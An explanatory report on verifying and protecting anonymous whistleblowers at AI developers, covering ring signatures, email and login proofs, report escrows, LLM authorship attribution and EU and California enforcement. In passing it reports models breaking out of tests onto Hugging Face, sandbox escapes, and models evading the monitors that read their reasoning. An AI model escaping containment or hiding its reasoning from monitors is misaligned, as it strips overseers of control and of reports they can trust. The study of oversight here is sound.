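| Computer modelling of a bomb | Iranian papers with similar text and figures | Iran did this before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, incompletely |
| Fitting a warhead to the missile | Visits to two workshops named in the file | The workshops exist |
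| Firing system, preparations for a test | Nothing new since 2011 | No finding |

The agency followed the rule fairly closely when it assessed the missile claims. It visited two workshops and confirmed that they matched the file's descriptions, but it did not conclude that anyone had made warhead parts there. A forger who knew Iranian industry could have named real workshops. The agency was equally careful about the firing system, for which it had only the file.

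The clearest exception is modelling, where the agency stated outright that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device, although Iran denied it and the main evidence came from other states. The secret material's resemblance to published Iranian papers supports its authenticity only if the material is older than the papers, because a forger could have copied phrases from anything already in print. The assessment does not give the dates needed to tell which came first.

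The agency concluded from all of this that Iran had coordinated a range of weapons-related activities before the end of 2003 and continued some of them afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The agency attached no probabilities to these conclusions, so readers cannot tell whether it was more certain about the detonators than about the modelling.

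Amano called the report "factual, technically sound and balanced" in remarks published by the IAEA. Kelley responded under the headline "Most PMD Claims Groundless" (PMD means "possible military dimensions"). That headline goes too far, because the agency had learned nothing new on several subjects, which left the 2011 claims unproven but not refuted. The agency's board adopted a resolution on the assessment on December 15, 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015).

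### The archive from Tehran

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of records. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented them in April as 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs. Iran dismissed them as fake. In July The New York Times reported that US and British officials had compared the archive with material from earlier spies and defectors and thought it genuine, though Israel had chosen which papers the newspaper's reporters saw.

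The archive described the same pre-2004 programme in much greater detail and included photographs that appear to show the chamber at Parchin. This makes it considerably more likely that the 2005 file was broadly authentic. It does not confirm every page in that file, such as the disputed warhead drawings. It also cannot persuade people who suspect that Israel forged some of the earlier documents, since the archive came through Israel too.

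Physical evidence was harder to dismiss. In 2011 the agency had placed a large 2003 explosives test "in the region of Marivan", a city near the Iraqi border. In 2015 it corrected this to a location *called* Marivan. That location is near the town of Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the city, and outside analysts connected the agency's later interest in it with the archive. Iran refused access for months in 2020 before letting inspectors take samples, in which they found particles of processed uranium.

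The agency could present those laboratory results to Iran without showing it any of the stolen documents. Iran eventually attributed the particles to an old mining operation at the site. In 2023 the agency accepted this as a possible explanation and had no further questions about the particles, but it stood by its view that Iran had carried out explosives tests there. In a May 2025 report, it concluded that Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme. The samples could show that uranium had been at the site, but the agency had to rely on other information to determine why it was there.

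## Proving that sources are insiders, and that several agree, without naming them

The IAEA received its file from governments, which could find out who had supplied it. A regulator that gets an anonymous message about an AI model may have nobody to ask who sent it. The sender might be an engineer on the test team, a competitor, an investor betting against the company or a stranger who made the claim up. A payslip would prove that the sender works at the company, but the regulator would then hold a name that a court could order it to disclose or a hacker could steal.

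Cryptographic methods can prove that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member they are. Related methods keep each person's report sealed until enough people have reported on the same thing.

### Ring signatures

An ordinary digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Since the public key belongs to a known person, a valid signature also identifies the signer.

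*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) described a signature without this drawback, called a **ring signature**. In the paper's example, a cabinet minister wants to leak a story about the prime minister. The minister signs it with their own private key and the public keys of all the other ministers. A journalist can then confirm that a member of the cabinet signed the story, but can't tell which one.

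A ring signature relies on a calculation that anyone can do with a member's public key but only that member can reverse, using their private key. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work for an AI developer, and Ana wants to sign a message whose hash is 60. In this toy version, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 95. Ana's public key raises a number to the 5th power, Ben's to the 7th and Chloe's to the 11th. A signature is three numbers, one per person, and it is valid if applying each person's key to their number gives results that add up to the hash.

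1. Ana picks random numbers for her colleagues, say 3 for Ben and 2 for Chloe.
2. She applies their public keys. 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 2, and 2¹¹ leaves 53.
3. The results must add up to 60, so her own must be 60 − 2 − 53 = 5.
4. With her private key, she finds the number that gives 5 when someone applies her public key. It is 25.
5. She sends the message with the three public keys and the numbers 25, 3 and 2.

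The checker applies the three public keys, gets 5, 2 and 53, and sees that they add up to 60. With numbers this small, anyone could find 25 by trial and error, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, so only someone with one of the private keys could make the total come out right. Ben could have produced the same signature by picking 25 for Ana and 2 for Chloe and then working out the 3. All three people are equally likely to have made it, so the checker's best guess is right one time in three, or one time in *r* for a group of *r* members. Neither faster computers nor seizing everyone's private keys would improve these odds.

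Rivest and colleagues show that adding up the results is not safe with real keys, because a forger can sometimes reach the target without any private key. Their scheme instead uses a chain of encryptions. The chain starts from a random number, mixes in the first member's result, encrypts the combination with a key made from the message's hash, then mixes in the next member's result, and so on. The signature is valid if the last output equals the starting number, which closes the ring. The signer can work forwards from the start and backwards from the end until the two calculations meet at the signer's place in the ring.

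Each extra ring member adds only one or two multiplications to the computation. The signature has to list every member, so for a ring of 3,000 employees with common 2,048-bit keys it would be about 1.6 megabytes, which is still practical.

The other members do not have to agree or even know. This protects the source, who would reveal themselves by asking, but it also attaches colleagues' names to an accusation they may never have seen.

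The scheme requires everyone in the ring to have a public key already, and the verifier needs a trustworthy list of which key belongs to whom. Many programmers have keys for signing code, but a regulator would have to match those keys to a company's staff. If the company supplied the list, it could add keys of its own and use them to send false tips.

The source also has to choose the ring. In the earlier example, 200 of the developer's 3,000 staff could open the transcripts of containment tests. A signature from a ring of those 200 would show that the source had access to them, which the Admiralty code cannot express for a first-time source. If the signature became public, it would also cut the developer's list of suspects from 3,000 to 200.

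Two variations could help a whistleblower. In the first, the whistleblower generates the other members' numbers from a secret seed and can reveal the seed later to prove authorship, for instance to claim a reward. Keeping the seed is risky because anyone who finds it can also prove who signed. In the second, the whistleblower adds the regulator's public key to the ring. The regulator knows it did not sign the message, so it can conclude that an insider did. If the message leaks, nobody else can rule out that the regulator signed it.

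### Proofs from email, logins and web pages

Almost everyone at a company has a work email address, and mail servers already sign most of the email they send. The signature, called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), helps recipients filter out spam with a forged sender. It covers the text of the email and details such as the sender, recipient and subject. The server's public key is in the internet's public directory of domain names. The large email providers have signed consistently since about 2017, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

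DKIM can also show that a leaked email is genuine, as with the 2016 leak of emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign (Willison, 2020). Willison also describes cryptographer Matthew Green's proposal that providers change their keys often and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a signature would no longer prove that a leaked one was real. An AI developer that did this could plausibly deny its own leaked emails. A verifier who receives a signed email should therefore immediately deposit a dated commitment to it and a copy of the company's current public key with a third party.

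Verifying a DKIM signature normally requires the whole email, including the recipient's name. ZK Email, an open-source project, replaces the email with a zero-knowledge proof. The source's computer takes the email and its signature as secret inputs. The verifier sees only the mail server's public key, a text pattern and whatever part of the email the source wants to reveal. The proof shows that the signature on the hidden email is valid and that the revealed part is the text that matches the pattern. For example, a source could reveal only that the sender's and recipient's addresses both end in the developer's domain. On a laptop, Londhe and colleagues produced proofs in as little as 3.8 seconds and checked one in about 0.2 seconds.

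The pattern should match the recipient as well as the sender, because a company also sends signed email to customers and job applicants. Even then, anyone who steals an internal email can produce the same proof as the employee who received it.

StealthNote, a message board where company staff post anonymously, uses Google logins. When an employee logs in with a work account, Google signs a token that contains their name, their email address and a hash of the message they want to post. Aztec, a privacy technology company, explains that the token alone would convince anyone that an employee wrote the message, but would also reveal which employee. StealthNote therefore publishes a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed a token with this hash and an email address at the company, and keeps the rest of the token hidden.

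A web page can provide evidence too, such as a LinkedIn profile with a confirmed work email address. Screenshots are easy to fake, and even a recording of the encrypted connection proves little, because the browser and the website share the same keys, so the user could have forged the website's half. TLSNotary, an open-source tool, has a notary hold part of the key during the session. The user can't forge the website's replies without the notary's help, and the notary can't read them. DECO, published by Cornell researchers in 2020, splits the key between the user and the verifier in a similar way. The user then gives a zero-knowledge proof of chosen facts about the page, which doesn't reveal the rest of it.

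Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built three such tools for Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology and government. One uses TLSNotary to show that a source's LinkedIn account lists a verified work address, without collecting the source's name. Another gives the source a unique code disguised as a grocery list. The source emails it from their work address, and a server checks the DKIM signature. The third confirms that the source is on the company's network, while hiding from the company which server they are contacting. This third tool fits poorly with the advice on Psst's site, where Psst tells visitors to leave if they are using a work device or network, because the employer may already have logged the visit.

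| Method | What a valid proof shows | Whom the verifier trusts | What the developer may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Someone with one of the listed keys signed the message | Whoever compiled the list of keys | Nothing |
| ZK Email | Someone has an email that the company's server signed | The company, to guard its signing key | Nothing, if the email is one the source already had |
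| Grocery list | Someone can send email from a company address | The company, to guard its signing key | An email to an unfamiliar address |
| StealthNote | Someone logged in with a company account | Google and the company's account managers | Perhaps a login to an outside service |
| TLSNotary and LinkedIn | An account lists a work address that LinkedIn once confirmed | The notary and LinkedIn | Nothing, if LinkedIn had already confirmed the address |
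| Network check | Someone connected from the company's network | Whoever runs the checking server | Traffic to a harmless-looking site |

The source has to trust people too. The server that receives the grocery list necessarily sees the sender's address, and Google knows who logged in to StealthNote. If the developer learns the address that collects the grocery lists, it can search its mail logs for everyone who wrote to that address.

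Most of these methods also rely on systems that the developer runs. The developer can create email addresses and accounts for people who do not exist, so it could use them to send a regulator many false insider tips and make the real ones harder to believe.

### What can still give a source away

A ring signature with 200 members hides which of them signed, but the contents of the message can narrow the group. A remark from the meeting in the earlier example would leave only nine possible signers. A second message from the same source narrows the group further, because the source must be someone who could have known the contents of both.

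Sharing a document can be riskier for a source than describing it, because the developer can give each reader a slightly different copy. Suppose a memo has ten places where the wording can vary, such as "begin" or "start". That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different copies, enough to give each of 1,000 readers their own. A leaked passage that covers three of those places narrows the 1,024 possible copies to 128. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the rest of the document, but not the varied wording in the part that the source reveals.

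Even the hash of a marked document can identify its reader, because the developer can hash every copy it handed out and look for a match. A commitment prevents this because it includes a secret random number.

Sources can avoid most marks by describing a document in their own words. Partly for this reason, Psst's safe, an online form for submitting information, accepts only typed text. But a developer can also vary the facts, for instance by telling one team that a test score was 41% and another that it was 43%. A description is also weaker evidence than a signed email, and it puts the source at risk of being identified by their writing style.

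*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can name a text's author without web access or samples of anyone's writing. The team used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, whose authors had never been public. A team member who had helped run the conference carried out this part alone, so the others never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, its score rose to 76% when it was given the public list of the conference's reviewers. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

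The result is directly relevant to whistleblowers at AI companies, because many AI researchers review for this conference and an employer has a list of its own staff. It applies less to people who are unfamiliar to the model. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but of none by people it rated as unknown. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports the same pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages but failed with people who had published nothing under their real names.

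An employer has its staff's emails and chat messages, and could give a model samples from every suspect even if the model could not already recognize their writing. Desai and colleagues did not test this, so their results for unknown authors probably understate the risk.

A text's subject can identify its author, as its style can. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only the title and abstract of a paper and asked which of five experts in the field had written it. An older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, put the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers on the same task. Random guessing would give 20%, so the researchers did worse than chance and comparing the model with them overstates its ability. Still, the model did twice as well as chance with very little text, and five is a realistic number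 of suspects once a tip mentions a particular meeting.

A source who writes repeatedly under one pseudonym gives investigators more clues to their identity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of what 338 users had posted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, after removing names and links. Using web search, the agents correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. All of these users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than a whistleblower would be. The researchers also tested agents on partly redacted interviews in which scientists described their own work, which is closer to a leak. The agents identified nine of the 33 scientists, though the researchers could not confirm every match.

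Rewriting a text with a language model removes much of its style. In *I Am No One* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues had models list a writer's habits and then rewrite blog posts and reviews without those habits, which cut authorship-test scores by 60–70%. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite 300 texts, then used letter patterns and word lengths to match each new version to its original. The match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 0.3% by chance.

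Unlike such a test, a frontier model can recognise what a text is about. When Desai and colleagues had texts rewritten to hide the author, two models' accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private peer reviews. For scientific papers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewriting is worth doing, but the source also has to leave out details that only a few people know. An employee of an AI developer should not use the employer's model for the rewriting, because the draft could end up in the company's logs. Running an open model on a personal computer avoids this.

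These methods can also point to the wrong person. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, 13% of its answers on recently published texts were wrong. Imitation can mislead a model too. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users. For 74 of the 166 accounts it knew best, it then attributed at least one of these imitations to the user it had imitated. A malicious insider could write a tip in a colleague's style, and a developer that trusted the model's answer would punish the colleague.

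Even a perfect proof that a source is an insider does not show that the source's claim is true. Curveball could have proved that he had worked for the employer he falsely accused. A second insider's report may add evidence, but someone has to report first.

### Holding reports until another arrives

The first person to accuse a company takes the largest risk, because nobody else has backed the accusation yet and the company has only one person to look for. Several people may therefore know about the same problem and each wait for someone else to report it. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in *Information Escrows* (2012) that people give their reports to a trusted intermediary, who passes a report on only if another person makes a matching one. Until then, the accused and the authorities learn nothing.

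The nonprofit Callisto built such a system for survivors of sexual assault at US universities. *Can a new form of cryptography solve the internet’s privacy problem?*, an article by Alex Bellos reposted by Dissent (2022), describes how a survivor enters their own name and something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or a social media account. The system encrypts both, so a hacker who copied the database could not read them.

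The encryption has to prevent even Callisto from reading a single report, but allow two reports about the same attacker to be decrypted. In Callisto's published design, the software calculates a straight line from the attacker's identifier, such as a phone number, so two people who enter the same identifier get the same line without knowing about each other. Each report contains one point on the line, and the key that decrypts the reports is the line's height at *x* = 0.

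Suppose the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first survivor's report contains the point (1, 10), and the second survivor's contains (2, 13). Anyone with both points can see that *y* rises by 3 when *x* rises by 1, so at *x* = 0 the line is at 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key.

The point (1, 10) alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key fits exactly one line through that point. If the line rises by 3 at each step, the key is 7, but if it falls by 90, the key is 100. The real system keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes every key equally likely. To require three reports, it could use a curve with an *x*² term, because two points do not determine such a curve.

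The line must stay secret. Phone numbers are easy to guess, so someone who could calculate the line for every number could open any report. Callisto's design therefore requires a separate server to help with each calculation, without learning the number. Each user also gets the same point every time, so nobody can create a match by reporting twice from one account.

### Psst and the problem of what counts as a match

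Psst has brought the idea to technology workers. Time reports that Psst opened its safe in January 2025. Users can talk to a volunteer lawyer right away, or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else reports similar concerns. Psst puts the two in touch only if both agree.

According to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), Psst's five employees still compared submissions by hand in August 2025, but the nonprofit planned to use an algorithm instead. ASML has built a prototype that encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports carry the same company name and type of issue, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". No single server operator could open a report early.

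There is little public evidence of how well the safe works. Columbia Journalism Review reported a "steady stream of submissions" in the first few weeks, but neither it nor Jones gives a number of matches. Psst lists press coverage of its support for former tech workers who accuse their employers of harming the public. This coverage shows that people use Psst's help, but not that the matching brought them together.

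Matching reports is harder for AI than for Callisto, because a phone number usually belongs to one person, while "AI safety" at a large developer could mean dozens of unrelated things. Suppose ten employees of one developer each submit a report under that label, two about each of five incidents. Only one of the other nine reports concerns the same incident as the first. If the system opens reports as soon as two have the same label, it will therefore open a matching pair only one time in nine. The other eight times, it will expose two people who cannot support each other's claims.

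A narrower label, such as the name of a model and the month of a test, would prevent most false matches but miss real ones. One employee might write "Model 2" where another uses an internal code name, or give the month when they heard about the test instead of when it happened. Human readers can recognise that two different descriptions fit the same event, but then the sources have to trust those readers, which the encryption was meant to make unnecessary. A reasonable compromise is to let software match on broad labels and have a lawyer speak to each source separately before anyone else sees the reports.

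The lawyer would also protect sources from managers who pose as sources. A manager who suspects that someone has submitted a report could submit a fake one with the same label and wait to be introduced to that person. A membership proof would not stop this, since the manager is an insider too.

One person might also pretend to be several. The original ring signature makes this easy, because nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same member. Linkable ring signatures, a later version, show when one key has signed twice without revealing whose it is. An escrow that counts reports needs something of this kind, because otherwise one employee could create a match alone.

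Waiting for a match can also keep a true and urgent report sealed. Suppose nine people know about a dangerous test result, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. There is a 39% chance that exactly one will report it, leaving that report unmatched, and less than a 25% chance that two or more will. An escrow should therefore let sources set a date on which a lawyer contacts them even without a match, or withdraw the matching condition if the danger grows.

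A real match shows that two people reported the same thing, but they may both have heard it from the same colleague. The second account would then add nothing, as the arithmetic of independent reports showed. Escrow has one advantage over most leaks, because each person writes before learning that the other has reported. If both describe the same unpublished detail, neither copied it from the other's report, though they could still share a source. People should therefore state on the escrow form whether they saw the event, saw a record of it or heard about it, and from whom. The escrow should seal these answers with the date, since anyone who reports after a news story may be repeating it.

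## From a tip to a legal demand: the EU AI Office and California's SB 53

A lawyer, a journalist or an escrow can pass on an insider's report, but only some public authorities can make the developer answer it. The European Union and California have both opened official reporting channels for insiders at AI companies, and the EU can follow up a tip by demanding documents or testing the model. These powers are hard to use without exposing the source.

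### The AI Office's inbox

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. People with a professional link to a provider can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can attach documents and don't have to give their names. Anyone else has to give a name and contact details on a separate form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

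The whistleblower tool has an inbox where sources can answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office can therefore ask sources how they know what they report, a question US intelligence agencies failed to ask Curveball until after the invasion of Iraq.

Legal protection came later. From August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff of AI companies, explains that this covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Most people who build frontier models at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. They can use the tool, but their main protection is the EU's Code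 of Practice, a voluntary set of rules for complying with the Act. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports serious risks from their models to the authorities. An engineer dismissed in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce that promise in an American court.

### Sorting the tips

An agency that accepts tips has to read them, and there can be a lot to read. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year. The SEC says two people sent more than 14,000 of those, which leaves about 11,000 from everyone else.

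The SEC attracts tips partly by paying for them. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC paid out $60 million in fiscal year 2025, a steep fall, and complained of frivolous award claims in its report to Congress that year. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 offers a reward, so their tip lines will probably receive fewer reports overall and fewer sent in the hope of money.

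The AI Office also has far fewer people than the SEC. It has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Suppose the Office received 500 tips a year, spent one working day on each and then investigated 50 of them for 20 days each. That would take 1,500 days, or about seven people working full time for a year. Forty specialists could manage this alongside their other work. But a language model can write thousands of plausible tips, and spending a day on each of 25,000 tips would take more than 110 people. The methods in the previous section can prove that a sender works for the developer without revealing the sender's name, which would let the Office start with the tips most likely to be true.

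Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that any agency receiving such reports needs technical experts on staff or quick access to them. They also want deadlines. The EU's directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent to reporting is the expectation that nothing will happen.

### What the Office can demand

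Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A tip that survives sorting could lead to these steps:

1. **A request for information.** Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, a law firm's copy of the text, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.
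2. **An evaluation of the model.** Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds for this: the information from the first step is insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or for its source code.
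3. **An order to act.** The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. Even an uninformative answer is therefore useful, because it commits the company to a version of events. If a second insider later sends a document that contradicts the answer, the Office can investigate whether the answer was false or misleading.

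The Office can act without a tip. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a formal alert about a model, or ask the Commission to request information. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on October 9, 2026 about models that had escaped control and how well people can still monitor new ones. A developer that receives questions after such a meeting could reasonably attribute them to the meeting rather than to someone on its staff.

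### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler found their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. Providers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about their safety obligations.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, described the topics to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one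 and fine the company if it doesn't answer that.

Other questions concerned the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Office has not explained publicly what the documents lacked, though its later questions give some indication. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

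It was reasonable to ask how many incidents there had been, since Anthropic had at first missed one of its four break-ins and OpenAI had not volunteered the wiki incident. When a company volunteers documents, it decides which events they cover, and it may not know about all of them. A company can still miss incidents when it answers a formal request, but the request lets the regulator define what counts as an incident and gives the company a reason to search thoroughly.

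The Commission also asked both companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Anonymous employees made a similar claim to Axios in November. A regulator can pursue such a claim this way without exposing anyone, because the question went to two companies, concerned a trend already discussed in public, and mentioned no particular test. However, a company can answer such a general question in equally general terms.

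On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

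The answer matters for most of the claims in the Axios reports, which concern unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply to the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market,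 as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

On the test itself, Scannell's reading of the text is more natural. The Commission's best textual argument may be that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan to try out its agents on Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's thinking described another theory to Bloomberg, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on any of this.

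A tip about an escape that damaged European computers would therefore give the Office a stronger legal basis to act than a tip that a model nearly escaped, or that it hides its reasoning from its monitors in the laboratory. The second kind of tip may be more valuable, since it could arrive before anyone is harmed. The Office could still respond to it by asking about the company's released models, because the Act clearly requires risk assessments for those. If the company uses the same security measures for all its models, its answer might also cover the unreleased one.

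Even where the Act applies, much depends on developers' own statements. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about their computing power and test results.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Stricter rules apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

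SB 53 gives special protection to California employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as help with making biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

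An engineer who maintains the test servers may not qualify for this protection. But as Kodama and Chen explain, an older state law protects any California employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from breaking their own published safety policies. An employee who reports that a model is dangerous has to meet the catastrophic-risk standard, but the older law may be enough if they can report instead that the company has misdescribed the danger.

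Neither law protects an employee who talks to Axios. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion piece by two whistleblower lawyers, praises SB 53 for banning contracts that stop staff from speaking publicly. But the passage from the law that Kodama and Chen quote bans only contracts that block reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. That list also omits the AI Office, so a California employee who reports to it may have less protection than one who reports to the Attorney General.

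Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. The channel can settle a misunderstanding quickly because the people who run it can open the company's files. But using it also warns the company about what the employee knows. If a regulator asks about the same matter two months later, the company will start by looking for whoever wrote the internal report.

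Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but not when this happens in tests designed to provoke it. The sandbox escapes that Anthropic measured in 1.5% of runs would probably not count. Large developers also submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. An insider who has seen both the assessment and the summary could report differences between them.

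| | EU AI Office | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a tip | The AI Office | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Documents | Can demand them under the AI Act | Receives set reports; Attorney General can subpoena more under general state law |
| Tests of the model | Can demand access | No specific power |
| Witnesses | No specific power in Articles 91 and 92 | Attorney General can subpoena them under general state law |
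| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

The two authorities could complement each other. California can question an engineer under oath and the AI Office can run tests on the model, but neither has a clear right to do what the other can.

### Proposals in Washington

No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. Secrecy agreements would not stop workers from reporting, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages. The bill sets no 50-victim threshold for danger, so it would cover many reports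 that SB 53's special protection does not.

Grassley's bill would protect sources without giving anyone new powers to investigate what they report. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would address enforcement by creating a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, an Auton AI News article (Mills, 2026), reports that they introduced it on September 24, 2026. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends.

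Federal agencies can already demand some safety information from AI companies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

### How a question exposes a source

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff. In March its safety team tests whether an unreleased model can get past the monitor that reads its reasoning, and the model succeeds in 74 of 400 runs, or 18.5%. Forty people know about the test, and five of them have seen the figure. One of the five sends the figure to the AI Office and adds that the company's risk report calls such behaviour "rare".

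The Office could follow this up with several questions. For each one, the table shows the anonymity set that would remain if the developer assumed a member of staff had prompted it.

| Question from the Office | Possible sources | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| What were the results of all your safety tests this year? | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| What were the results of the March test of the reasoning monitor? | 40 | 1 in 40 |
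| Why does your report say "rare" when the rate was 18.5%? | 5 | 1 in 5 |

The last question is the most natural for an investigator to ask and the hardest for the company to evade, but asking it would also reveal to the company that one of five people has talked.

These chances hold only if the developer suspects everyone equally. In practice, the source has often complained to a manager first. If one of the five had complained, the developer might consider her ten times as likely as any other employee to have contacted the Office. After the last question, it would put the probability that she is the source at 10 / (10 + 4), or 71%. The probability would be 10 / (10 + 39), or 20%, after the question about the March test, and only 0.5% after the broadest question. She may not be the source, in which case the regulator has put an innocent person's job at risk.

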